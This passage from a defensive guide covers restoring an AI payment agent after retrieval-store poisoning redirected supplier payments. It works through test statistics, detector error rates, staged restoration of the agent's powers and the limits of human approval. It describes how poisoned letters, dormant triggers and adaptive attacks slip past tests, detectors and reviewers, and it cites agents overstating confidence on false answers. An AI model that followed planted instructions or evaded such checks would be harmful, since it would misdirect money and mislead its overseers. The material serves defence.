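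The approvers need criteria before they see any results. AWS warns that checkpoints without stated criteria lead to inconsistent decisions. It also warns against requiring human approval for every change regardless of risk, because the delays tempt people to bypass the process. The full evidence set should be required for re-enabling an agent that has sent money to a thief, but not for a minor change such as rewording one of its email templates.

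### How pressure shows in the record

Staff are making 400 payments a day by hand, and the end of the month is coming. Nobody is likely to write "we skipped the tests because we were in a hurry", but haste tends to leave traces. The following signs are inferences, not research findings:

- The approval has an earlier timestamp than the last test result.
- Someone changed the pass mark after seeing a failure.
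- The team ran a failed test again until it passed and kept only the last run.
- An unproven claim has become a "low risk" without any new evidence.
- A temporary exception has no end date and no owner.
- The same name appears under the repair and the approval.

Discarding failed runs is the most misleading of these. If an attack works one time in five, a single rerun comes out clean 80% of the time. The company should store every run in a log that the repair team cannot edit, along with the decision and the reasons for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include a decision log of this kind in their advice on incidents.

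Reducing the pressure to return the agent to service is better than catching the effects of that pressure. AWS recommends written procedures for doing an agent's work by hand, including criteria for returning to automation. A company that has practised paying suppliers manually can keep its agent suspended for longer.

Government advice also supports patience. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies issued jointly, recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*). The advice is about deployment in general, but an agent that has already failed calls for more caution than a new one.

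### When a vendor runs the agent

Many companies rent their agents from vendors, who may hold the logs, the index and the memories. In the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical case of a call-centre assistant with a poisoned FAQ, the model's developer replies that the model was working normally, and the provider that adapted it reports no abnormalities in its training logs. Both statements could be true because the poison was in the FAQ, but neither helps the customer find it.

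"Our systems are operating normally" is therefore no evidence for any of the six claims. A customer can ask for:

- retrieval, memory and tool logs for its own tasks
- the exact model version, and the dates of any changes to it
- source records and hashes for its documents and memories
- a list of the system's components, known as a software bill of materials
- all test results, including failures, and the names or roles of those who wrote the tests
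- a test copy in which it can plant its own items
- a live demonstration of the emergency stop

The AI Safety Institute discusses bills of materials for AI as a way to trace models, data and their dependencies through a supply chain. It adds that a bill of materials is not an analysis of how a system behaves, so the customer would still need the tests.

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the robustness of the model and the security of the infrastructure, and customers responsible for controlling prompts and context and detecting incidents. An index that the provider hosts and the customer fills doesn't fit clearly into either set of responsibilities. CoSAI says contracts must define who does what in an incident. A customer that waits until its agent has caused a loss to negotiate those terms will be in a weak position.

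A vendor may have a fair reason to refuse to share records, such as protecting other customers' data. It could then redact the records, let the customer inspect them under supervision, or pay an independent tester to report on them. If it offers none of these, the customer should mark the affected claims as unproven, even if its past experience with the vendor has been good.

The customer can still run attack variants and ordinary tasks from outside, through the normal interface, but it can't tell a clean store from one whose poison takes effect only on a trigger. It can also hold the bank credentials itself and require its own approval before each payment. If even that is impossible, the vendor's agent should not handle payments.

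### The invented company's evidence set

All the figures are invented. The company runs its own agent, so it can fill in all six claims. The finance director set the criteria before testing began.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the cause | Logs link the first letter to the changed bank details and all 13 payments to the thief; the change disappears when testers mask the letter | Proven |
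| The entry path is closed | The thief had used a stolen portal password; test letters sent through the portal and by email stayed in the holding area after the nightly import | Proven |
| The knowledge store is traceable to verified sources | About 940,000 passages have matching source records; about 60,000 from an old shared mailbox have none | Unproven |
| The agent resists the original attack and variants of it | Bad change in 17 of 20 replays on the old store and none of 20 on the cleaned one; in 3 of 40 variants the agent proposed a false account, and the software held all three changes | Meets the criterion that no false change takes effect |
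| The agent still does its ordinary work | 288 of 300 ordinary tasks correct, compared with 290 before the incident | Accepted by the accounts-payable manager |
| Monitoring and a tested way to suspend the agent are in place | A planted letter set off the alert; the duty officer disabled both payment tools in four minutes | Proven |

Four hundred payments over an eight-hour day is about three every four minutes, so the drill also shows roughly how many bad payments could go out between an alert and a full stop.

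Removing the untraced emails from the index would be the simplest way to make the store traceable. The company would then have to repeat the replays, variants and ordinary tasks, because it ran them on a store that included those emails. The accounts-payable manager also objects that staff rely on the agent to find old agreements in that mailbox.

The finance director therefore keeps the emails searchable, leaves the claim unproven, and does not let the agent use the tool that changes bank details. Staff will make those changes after calling the supplier. The payment tool can pay only accounts already on file, so a false account number in an old email cannot redirect a payment. An old email could still cause the agent to pay a bill twice or pay the wrong amount. The finance director accepts that risk in writing and includes a date by which staff must trace the emails or delete them.

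## Setting the thresholds

The finance director required that no false change of bank details take effect, and none did in 40 variant attacks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if one attack in 20 worked, 40 independent attacks would still all fail about 13% of the time. The company therefore needs to work out what attack success rate its tests can rule out, and then decide what rate it can accept.

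### What a clean run proves

Let p be the true attack success rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 tests, 0.05^(1/40) is about 0.928, so the bound is 7.2%. If the true success rate were any higher, more than 95% of 40-test runs would include at least one successful attack. The quick approximation 3/n gives 7.5%. Medical researchers use the same shortcut when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects.

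The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance the rate is below 7.2%, because that probability would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before testing.

The table shows how many tests it takes to reach three bounds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figures for clean runs, 299 and 2,995.

| 95% upper bound | Tests needed with no success | Tests needed with one success |
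|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last column comes from the chance of seeing at most one success, which is (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). With p at 1% and n at 473, the two terms are 0.86% and 4.12%, which add up to just under 5%.

Allowing one success takes more tests, but it rejects fewer good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would fail the 299-test version about 26% of the time and the 473-test version about 8% of the time. The company has to choose one version before testing. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one success, and then runs another 174 in the hope of passing under the other rule. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

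The usual error bars are no help with a clean run. The standard error is commonly calculated as √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed success rate, so when q is zero the report reads "0% ± 0%" whether the team ran 20 tests or 20,000. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval for small test sets. They consider the exact method behind the table slightly too cautious, but this makes almost no difference for a clean run. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every rate as equally likely requires 298 tests instead of 299.

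The company's agent proposed a false change in 3 of the 40 variants, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of false proposals is about 18%. The software held all three, but three tests are too few to show that it is reliable, since the upper bound on its failure rate would be 63%. Because the software applies a fixed rule, engineers can also read the code and send it thousands of fake changes without running the model. It therefore makes sense to demand no failures from the software and to judge the model statistically.

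Showing that a fix has improved the agent takes far more tests than bounding the attack success rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,679 tests of each version. A company with a few hundred tests should be wary of claiming that its new safeguards halved the risk.

### Why similar tests count for less

Few teams can think of 300 unrelated attacks. A team is more likely to write 30 and make ten versions of each. If the agent resists one version of an attack, it will probably resist the other nine, so testing those nine adds little.

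Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and ρ is the within-group correlation, which is 0 when results in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are always identical. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, D is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 tests then provide as much information as about 300/5.5, or 55, independent tests, and the 3/n rule gives a bound of about 5.5% instead of 1%.

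Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the formula for a bound gives only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from group to group, gives about 3.4% for the same example. The true bound depends on how the rates vary, but both figures are several times the 1% that a careless reading of "300 clean tests" would suggest.

A correlation of 0.5 would be high in some fields. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes values above 0.4 as uncommon in studies of disease. But even a modest correlation matters when groups are large. In one of Stevenson's examples, a survey visits 75 households in each village to see whether they still use a donated stove. The design effect is 15.8, even though the correlation is only 0.2.

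Miller (2024) offers some evidence from language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares ordinary standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions, using Anthropic models on three public tests. The corrected errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. The 1.88 figure comes from MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Squaring it gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between results in the same group of ten. At that correlation, 300 tests in groups of ten would give about as much information as 85 independent ones. Mathematics problems are not attacks, so this is only a rough guide to what a company should expect from ten versions of one letter.

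The company can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. It could run the same groups of attacks with the safeguards off, when some should succeed, and measure how similar the results are within each group. If it has no time for that, it can report the worst case, a correlation of 1, in which the 300 tests count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

Repeating one test is an extreme form of grouping. The 20 clean replays on the repaired store put an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate for that one invoice and provide almost no evidence about other invoices. They are good evidence that the original letter no longer affects the agent, because the agent failed 17 of 20 times when that letter was present. They are much weaker evidence against a leftover poisoned item that works only 5% of the time, since 20 replays would all be clean about 36% of the time even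 with that item present.

A team also has to define what counts as one test. If a red teamer spends an afternoon adjusting a single attack after each failure, Kaur counts the whole afternoon as one trial. *AgentRedBench* (2026) shows how much this choice can change the reported success rate. Its attackers had up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios against eight models, and they succeeded in 1,017 model-scenario pairs, or about 59%. Of those successes, 64.8% came on the first attempt, so allowing only one attempt would have given a rate of about 38%.

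### The bound covers only the attacks in the sample

Suppose the company runs 299 independent attacks, all of them letters from suppliers, and none succeeds. The 1% bound applies only to letters like those. It wouldn't cover an instruction that the thief hides in a calendar invitation, even if the company tested 3,000 more letters. Kaur states formally that without an assumption connecting the test attacks to the real ones, a clean result puts no upper limit on the real success rate.

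Attackers choose what to send, which is a bigger problem than sample size. Even a random sample of past attacks, if the company had one, would be a poor guide to future ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around a particular defence, got past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks should never be the only reason to give an agent back its payment tool.

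Hard attacks make a better test. Researchers tried the successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition on other models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A company that collects its test attacks from an old or weak model is therefore likely to get an easy test.

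Kaur's analysis also supports using better attacks rather than more of them. A test is more informative the more its results differ between safe and unsafe systems. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because 90% of safe systems would survive it but only 10% of unsafe ones. Matching that with a fixed set of prompts that each succeed 0.1% of the time on an unsafe system and 0.05% on a safe one would take about 4,400 failed prompts. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a company would have to measure such rates on systems it already knows to be safe or unsafe. The preserved poisoned store is useful for this as a known unsafe case.

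### Why inspection cannot prove a store clean

The attack tests provide little evidence about poison that no test retrieved, so the finance director might also ask staff to read a sample of the store. If five of 1,000,000 passages are poisoned, staff who read a random 1% would read 10,000 passages. Each poisoned passage has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

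To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five poisoned passages, staff would have to read about 45% of the store, or 450,000 passages, since 1 − (1 − 0.45)^5 ≈ 0.95. Up to four could still remain. To have a 95% chance of finding all five, staff would have to read about 99% of the store.

Those figures also hold only if a reader recognises poison on sight. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that human reviewers flagged between 14.7% and 83.3% of poisoned documents, depending on the type. At the lower rate, staff who read the entire store would have only a 55% chance of noticing at least one of the five passages.

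Vets use sampling to show that a country is free of a disease, and Stevenson mentions countries that want to regain that status after an outbreak. The vets choose a level of infection, such as 1% of animals, and test enough animals to rule it out. That is reasonable for a disease that would spread to many animals if it were present, but five letters in an index can do damage without spreading. Only 299 perfect checks would rule out a 1% level, yet 1% of this store is 10,000 passages, so nearly that many could still be poisoned. Absolute proof would require a perfect test of every individual, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains, and no such test exists for animals or letters.

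Vets also sample more heavily where the risk is higher, and the company should do the same. If 2,000 of its passages mention bank details, staff can check each one against a verified record. This would find false account numbers far more reliably than a random sample of any practical size, but it would miss an instruction that never mentions an account.

### What a detector adds

Software can read all million passages, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On this store it would flag an average of 4.75 of the five poisoned passages, along with about 10,000 clean ones. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of flags that are correct:

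PPV = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of items that are actually bad, η is the detector's sensitivity and φ is its false-alarm rate. With π at 0.000005, η at 0.95 and φ at 0.01, about 0.05% of flags are correct, or one in 2,100.

Such a detector would still be useful because it would narrow a million passages to about 10,000, which one person could read in 21 working days at a minute each. But deleting everything it flagged would remove about 10,000 genuine passages, and the detector would have a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five poisoned passages.

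Published detectors vary widely, and some are much worse than this invented one. *RAGuard* (2026) tested a text classifier on pairs of genuine and poisoned documents. On the Natural Questions data, about 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only about 22% of the poisoned documents. The 85% figure depends on half of the test documents being poisoned. The same results imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%, so on the invented store the classifier would find one poisoned passage and flag 40,000 clean ones. In AgentRedBench, one commercial guard flagged 13.6% of harmless items and only 9.8% of attacks, so a flag from it was, if anything, evidence that the item was harmless.

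Detectors that examine the agent's retrieved text or its answers do better. *RevPRAG* (2024) caught roughly 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers by analysing the model's internal activity. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports catching over 90% of attacks in nearly all its tests, and false-alarm rates below 10% when the settings favour fewer alarms. With more balanced settings, the detection rate stayed above 80%. A company could use these tools to monitor a running agent, but not to confirm that a store is clean, because they cover only the text that the agent retrieves in response to a question. If the company checked each of an agent's 400 daily payments once, even a 10% false-alarm rate would mean 40 needless alerts a day.

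The same arithmetic applies to software that scores attack tests. *Agentic Security* describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper puts such pattern-matching scorers at roughly 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-alarm rate. If 3 of 300 attacks worked, such a scorer would report about 92 successes. For a payment agent, testers can avoid most of these errors by checking whether the account number in the simulated supplier record has changed.

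### Deriving a threshold from the stakes

None of this settles whether 1% is good enough. The answer depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that keeping the agent suspended costs the company 20,000 euros a day and a repeat of the theft would cost 500,000. A day of operation is cheaper than a day of suspension when

daily probability of a repeat × 500,000 < 20,000

The break-even probability is 4%. If the company could cap the loss from a repeat at 50,000 euros, the break-even probability would rise to 40%.

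The tests measure how often an attack succeeds, so the company also has to estimate how many attacks will reach the agent each day. The thief uploaded five letters in five working days, so one a day is a reasonable guess for a period of active attack. The next table shows how many clean, independent tests are needed to keep the 95% upper bound on the daily probability of a successful attack at or below break-even.

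| Attacks per day | Repeat costs 500,000 euros | Loss capped at 50,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 6 |
| 10 | 734 | 59 |

For instance, with ten attacks a day and a 4% limit on the daily chance that at least one succeeds, the success rate per attack must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.04, which gives 0.41%. Establishing a bound that low takes 734 tests in which no attack succeeds. Capping how much the agent can lose reduces the number of tests by more than 90% and requires no assumption about how clever the next attack will be. For most companies, setting that cap will be a better use of a week than writing 700 attacks.

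The cap has to limit the total loss from a repeat. A limit of 50,000 euros a day in the payment software does not do this, because the theft may continue until somebody notices. In the invented incident, the supplier complained nine working days after the first payment to the thief. At the daily limit, the loss over nine days would be 450,000 euros, nearly as much as the loss without a cap.

Kaur similarly derives a threshold from the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Here the ratio is 25, so the odds that the agent is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 25, a probability of 3.8%. This is slightly below 4% because Kaur counts the cost of delay only when the system was safe. Kaur's method also accounts for what the company believed before testing. If the company thought the agent was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the tests must reduce the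 odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 25. If the company thought there was only a 10% chance that the agent was unsafe, a factor of about 2.8 would be enough. Someone outside the repair team should supply that starting estimate.

### What the break-even figure leaves out

At a daily probability of 40%, the company would expect a theft every two or three days. Few finance directors would accept that, even though the expected costs balance. Break-even is a poor target because it is the highest risk at which returning the agent to service could pay for itself.

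The calculation also compares one day of suspension with one day of operation, but a day of repairs lowers the risk on every later day. If the daily probability is 2%, well below break-even, and one more day of work would halve it, that day costs 20,000 euros and then saves an expected 5,000 euros per day of operation while the threat lasts. The savings would cover the cost after four days.

The most serious omission is harm to other people. The 500,000 euros covers only the company's own losses, but a small supplier that goes unpaid for three weeks may be unable to pay its staff. If the company valued that harm at another 300,000 euros, the break-even probability would drop to 2.5%. Some harms can't sensibly be priced, and the law forbids others at any cost. For an agent that ranks job applicants or sorts urgent hospital messages, a calculation based only on the operator's costs would be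 the wrong starting point.

The inputs are guesses too. An average loss of 500,000 could include a small chance of losing ten million, which might bankrupt the company. The company should redo the calculation with a repeat costing twice as much and a suspension costing half as much, which lowers the break-even figure from 4% to 1%. If this changes the decision, the case for returning the agent is not strong.

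### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

There seems to be no published numeric threshold for returning an agent to service after poisoning, although one may exist in some industry's rules. The nearest figure is in AWS guidance, which gives a 50% error rate as an example of when to cut an agent off from an outside service it depends on. That figure is for services that stop working, and an agent that sends every payment to a thief without technical errors would never reach it. A company therefore has to choose its own numbers or decide without any.

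The main reason to set the thresholds in advance is the pressure to restart the agent. Kaur recommends recording the types of harm, the rate the tests should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. A number fixed in advance also lets an outsider check the decision later.

The case against a numerical threshold is that it can hide how serious a failure was. One success in 473 tests counts the same whether the agent sent a harmless email or emptied an account. In Kaur's 520 tests, a single success is evidence for a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, since the higher rate would have produced about five. But a success that testers can reproduce also proves that the agent is capable of the harmful act, however many other tests it passes. A company that cares about its pass mark may also start writing easier attacks to reach it.

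Fixed thresholds seem better as a minimum. The company would set one for each harmful action, with a stricter limit for changing bank details than for drafting an email. If the agent missed a threshold, its ability to take that action would stay switched off. Meeting the threshold would not oblige anyone to switch it on. A security lead who thought the attacks were too easy could still object, and someone would read the full record of every successful attack, including those within the allowance. If engineers changed the agent in response to one, the test count would restart at zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different version.

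## Giving powers back in stages

An agent that meets its thresholds may still be reading poisoned passages that the tests missed. If the company switches everything back on at once, one missed passage can do its full damage, and investigators will have to treat every source and tool as a possible cause. Restoring one power at a time limits the damage and leaves fewer possible causes to check.

Recent proposals for agents in general work in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, with wider autonomy "earned rather than granted by default". *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An agent must meet set criteria to move up and drops back automatically if its results get worse. Both proposals rely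 on a record of good work, but AgentPoison showed that such a record is weak evidence after poisoning.

Matsuoka deals directly with recovery from latent compromise, meaning hidden instructions that wait for a trigger. The recommended order is roughly this:

1. Revoke the agents' credentials, cut their outside network access and stop them from synchronising with one another.
2. Rebuild memories and indexes from records of known origin, instead of restoring whole databases that nobody has examined.
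3. Issue new credentials, check the rules in the software that authorises tool calls, and run canary tests, which are small trials meant to reveal a remaining fault cheaply.
4. Return network and messaging powers in increments.

Matsuoka does not specify how large the increments should be or what an agent must show before receiving the next one, and no experiment tests the sequence. The eight stages below are therefore mostly inferred from that sequence and ordinary software practice.

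### Eight stages

In the table, a serious fault is an answer, proposal or payment changed by planted or false text. Ordinary mistakes should be counted separately. The invented company's agent got 12 of 300 ordinary tasks wrong in testing, so an error-free month is unlikely.

| Stage | Power restored | Exit condition | Stop condition | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests on the cleaned store | None | Thresholds met, including after a restart and a restore from backup | An attack that gets a harmful action past the software | Every proposed tool call |
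| 2. Shadow run | Processing live requests, with outputs recorded and not used | Staff can explain every difference between the agent's proposals and their own payments | A serious fault | Differences from staff decisions |
| 3. Read-only answers | Answering staff from a few verified sources | Enough checked answers with no serious fault | An answer that repeats a quarantined claim | The passage behind each answer |
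| 4. Approved actions | Proposing payments | Enough proposals with no serious fault, and reviewers who catch planted test cases | A serious fault, or too many missed test cases | Rejections and time per decision |
| 5. Automatic actions under a cap | Making small payments alone | Enough payments with no serious fault, all checked against invoices | A serious fault, or unchecked payments that reach the cap | Recipients, amounts and duplicates |
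| 6. Wider sources | Reading one more source at a time | Enough payments that used the new source, with no serious fault | A poisoned item in the new source | What each task retrieved |
| 7. Memory writes | Saving new memories | A full billing cycle, with stable results on a fixed set of tests | A memory that contains payment instructions or has no source record | New memories and the tasks that retrieve them |
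| 8. Full operation | Normal limits | None, because monitoring continues | Any serious fault | All of the above, with smaller samples |

Going back one stage is not always enough. If the company finds poison in a source it had already verified, its search was incomplete, and the agent should return to offline tests while investigators search again. A fault from a newly opened source may only require closing that source.

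An agent should lose powers more easily than it regains them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system in which an agent needs both evidence and a person's recorded authorisation to gain autonomy in a skill, but loses that autonomy automatically when quality drops. The evidence is the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct, which must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three test periods earlier. Taken literally, the second requirement would block an agent that already needed no corrections, since its rate cannot fall below zero. A payment agent that worked well before the poisoning should therefore have to meet a fixed standard but not have to show improvement. The paper's small pilot scored the quality of written advice and did not test the promotion rules.

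### Why this order

Offline tests come first because they are quick and cannot hurt anyone. The company's evidence set already contains replays and attack variants, but these do not cover every way the poison could return. Matsuoka recommends testing across restarts, restored backups, synchronised profiles and memory compaction, in which an agent condenses old memories to save space.

In the shadow run, the agent also proposes payments for real invoices, while staff keep paying by hand without seeing its proposals. Each staff payment can therefore be used as an independent check on the agent's proposal. Once staff start approving proposals, their decisions are no longer independent, because a clerk who sees a suggested account number may simply accept it.

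*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running reliable software, calls this technique traffic teeing. It warns that copied requests can influence the live system, for example through a shared cache, and that artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers. The shadow agent therefore needs its own copy of the store and a simulated payment tool. But with a simulated tool, the agent never sees a bank reject a payment, so the company won't learn how the agent would react.

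An agent limited to read-only answers can't move money, but it can still influence people. Signed contracts and supplier records that staff have checked are good first sources. Each answer should link to the passage behind it so that people can check it without relying on the agent's stated confidence, since Salesforce's agents reported higher confidence when they gave false answers.

When the agent starts to propose payments, it has to read one unverified text, the invoice, which can carry a hidden instruction however carefully the company has chosen its other sources. The payment software must therefore enforce its own limits. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested such limits with two small open models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but software that tied each action to the user's task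 let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, so a determined thief would probably succeed more often.

The cap in stage 5 should apply to the total value of payments that staff have not yet checked against invoices. Suppose 300 of the 400 daily payments are under 500 euros each and add up to 45,000 euros. The agent may make these alone, but the software stops it when unchecked payments reach 50,000 euros. If staff skip a day's checks, the agent soon stops. Unlike a daily limit, this cap keeps the total loss within 50,000 euros, as long as the checks catch bad payments.

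Memory writes come late because they let one bad task affect later ones. They also change the agent, so one that saves memories every day is no longer quite the agent that passed last month's tests. Chen and colleagues therefore propose running a fixed set of safety tests at intervals and measuring how far the agent's decisions have moved from their starting point. This detects only change, so a person has to judge whether the change is for the worse.

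### Sources first or actions first

The main choice in this sequence is to let the agent make small payments before it reads more widely. There is a good argument for the opposite order, because reopening every source while people still approve every payment could expose leftover poison before the agent can act alone.

The case for restoring actions first is that, with only a small set of verified sources, there are few possible causes to check when something goes wrong. The agent also becomes useful sooner, because it can pay most routine invoices using contracts and supplier records. The cap limits the loss if restoring actions first turns out to be a mistake.

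The company can get most of the benefit of both orders by sending any payment that relied on a new source back to a person. Chen and colleagues describe several levels of influence a text can have, from background the agent may only see to text that can authorise an action. A reopened mailbox could start as background for answers, later support proposals that need approval, and only then support automatic payments.

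Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a similar rule. Software tracked whether the agent had read untrusted text and, once it had, sent even moderately risky actions to a reviewer. This reduced the success rate of a fully compromised model from 23.1% to 8.7%. Sending only the most dangerous actions to a reviewer made no difference, because the software had already blocked all of those. The reviewer was a formula, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

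Restoring sources first is better for an agent that mostly answers research questions, since reading is its main job. It is also better if the operator cannot tell which sources influenced an action.

Whichever order the company chooses, it should not widen the agent's sources and actions at the same time. Suppose it reopens the supplier mailbox and raises the payment limit from 500 to 5,000 euros on the same Monday. On Wednesday, the agent pays a 3,000-euro invoice twice. An email may have misled the agent, or it may always have made this mistake on larger invoices, and people used to catch it. The company can probably eventually find out which from retrieval logs and reruns, but until then it has to reverse both changes. Google strongly advises running only one canary deployment at a time for much the same reason.

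A planned experiment that varies both settings and compares the results would need a fair number of failures, and here even one does a lot of damage.

### Other agents can bring the poison back

Matsuoka warns that a repaired agent may synchronise with another that still carries the poison. In a worked example with assumed figures, poison spreads between two types of agents. It would die out within either type alone, because each infected agent passes it to fewer than one other on average. When the two types also infect each other, the growth factor rises to 1.092 per generation, so the spread can sustain itself. Isolating the agents and stopping poison from persisting cuts the factor to 0.381.

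If the invented company's customer-service agent read one of the false letters and saved the supplier's "new" account number to memory, it could write that number into a support ticket, and the payment agent could read the ticket. The company has to clean both agents before it reconnects them. Messages from the customer-service agent count as a source, so the company holds them back until stage 6, as it does with any other source.

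### What canary releases can show

Software companies have long released changes in stages. Google defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The part of the service that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%.

That 1% is easy to overlook, so Google recommends measuring the canary separately from the control. It also prefers running the two at the same time over comparing results before and after, because conditions change from week to week. The invented company could randomly split similar invoices between the agent and staff, then compare their results for the same week.

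The analogy with software fails for dormant poison, the case that matters most here. A canary finds faults that ordinary requests set off, but those requests may never contain the poison's trigger. Matsuoka notes that a trigger might depend on a date, a language, a tool permission or a memory that is missing from the test environment. A poisoned passage about a supplier who bills once a year could stay in the index undetected through every stage. More traffic helps only if it includes the trigger, and an attacker may control when the trigger appears.

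Comparison with a control can also mislead. *Canary analysis* (2018), an article on Google's automated system, describes testing whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, without trying to establish absolute health. If the agent and a clerk look up the same falsified supplier record, both will pay the thief and the comparison will show no difference. The company also needs an absolute check, such as comparing account numbers with a list that staff have confirmed by phone.

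The share of traffic is also a poor measure of exposure, because a single payment can be larger than all the others that day. Unlike a software bug, a thief who learns about the cap can send invoices just below it or wait until the company lifts it.

New attack tests should continue through every stage, on an isolated copy of the agent with that stage's sources and powers. These tests cover requests that don't come up in a quiet week of live payments, which shows only how the agent handles ordinary invoices.

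### How long a stage should last

The company has to watch 2,995 payments to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 payments. This uses the same formula as the attack tests. At 400 payments a day, it takes about eight working days. The calculation assumes that faults are independent, that they occur at a steady rate and that somebody recognises the fault.

How long the test takes depends on how many payments the agent handles. A small canary, in which it makes only 10% of them, or 40 a day, is safer each day but extends the same test to 75 working days.

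Invoices also arrive in cycles. If a supplier bills once a month, on any of 21 working days, an eight-day stage has only about a 38% chance of including its invoice. Poison that concerns only this supplier would probably go unnoticed, even after the agent had processed 3,200 payments. The exit condition should therefore specify both how many payments the agent must process and which types of supplier they must include. Testers can supply simulated invoices for any type that doesn't appear.

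The company also has to allow time to notice a theft. The original theft went unnoticed for nine working days, so an eight-day stage that relied on complaints could appear successful even if a theft happened on its first day. Staff can shorten the wait by checking each day's payments the next morning. Otherwise, the agent should stay at its current stage for at least another nine days before it gains more power.

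### What a person can catch

Most production systems ask for approval of one command or tool call at a time, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A single call can look harmless even when the task as a whole is harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but a hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

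Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
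| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of the single statement is less certain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The volunteers were unpaid and not necessarily accountants, so trained staff might do better. But half of the requests were unsafe, and a clerk who sees one bad payment in several thousand has less reason to stay alert.

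Even with the best screen, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Staff would need about 3.7 hours a day to review 400 payments at 33.2 seconds each, and if they rejected legitimate payments as often as the volunteers did, they would hold up 57 legitimate payments a day.

Repeated requests make it more likely that a bad one gets approved. If a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests and the agent makes ten attempts, at least one gets through 65% of the time. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised model with no software limits eventually got a severe action past the reviewer in every episode. Even with a reviewer who never tired, it succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. They propose an approval budget, where the software refuses further requests after a fixed number in one task. With a limit of three attempts, the chance of a bad request getting through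 in the first example falls from 65% to 27%.

Approval should also apply only to what the reviewer saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which each approval covers one exact tool call and expires, so an agent cannot reuse it for a different payment.

### Measuring the reviewers

A low rejection rate may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks", in which reviewers receive planted test cases, but report no results from them. The invented company could run such checks as follows:

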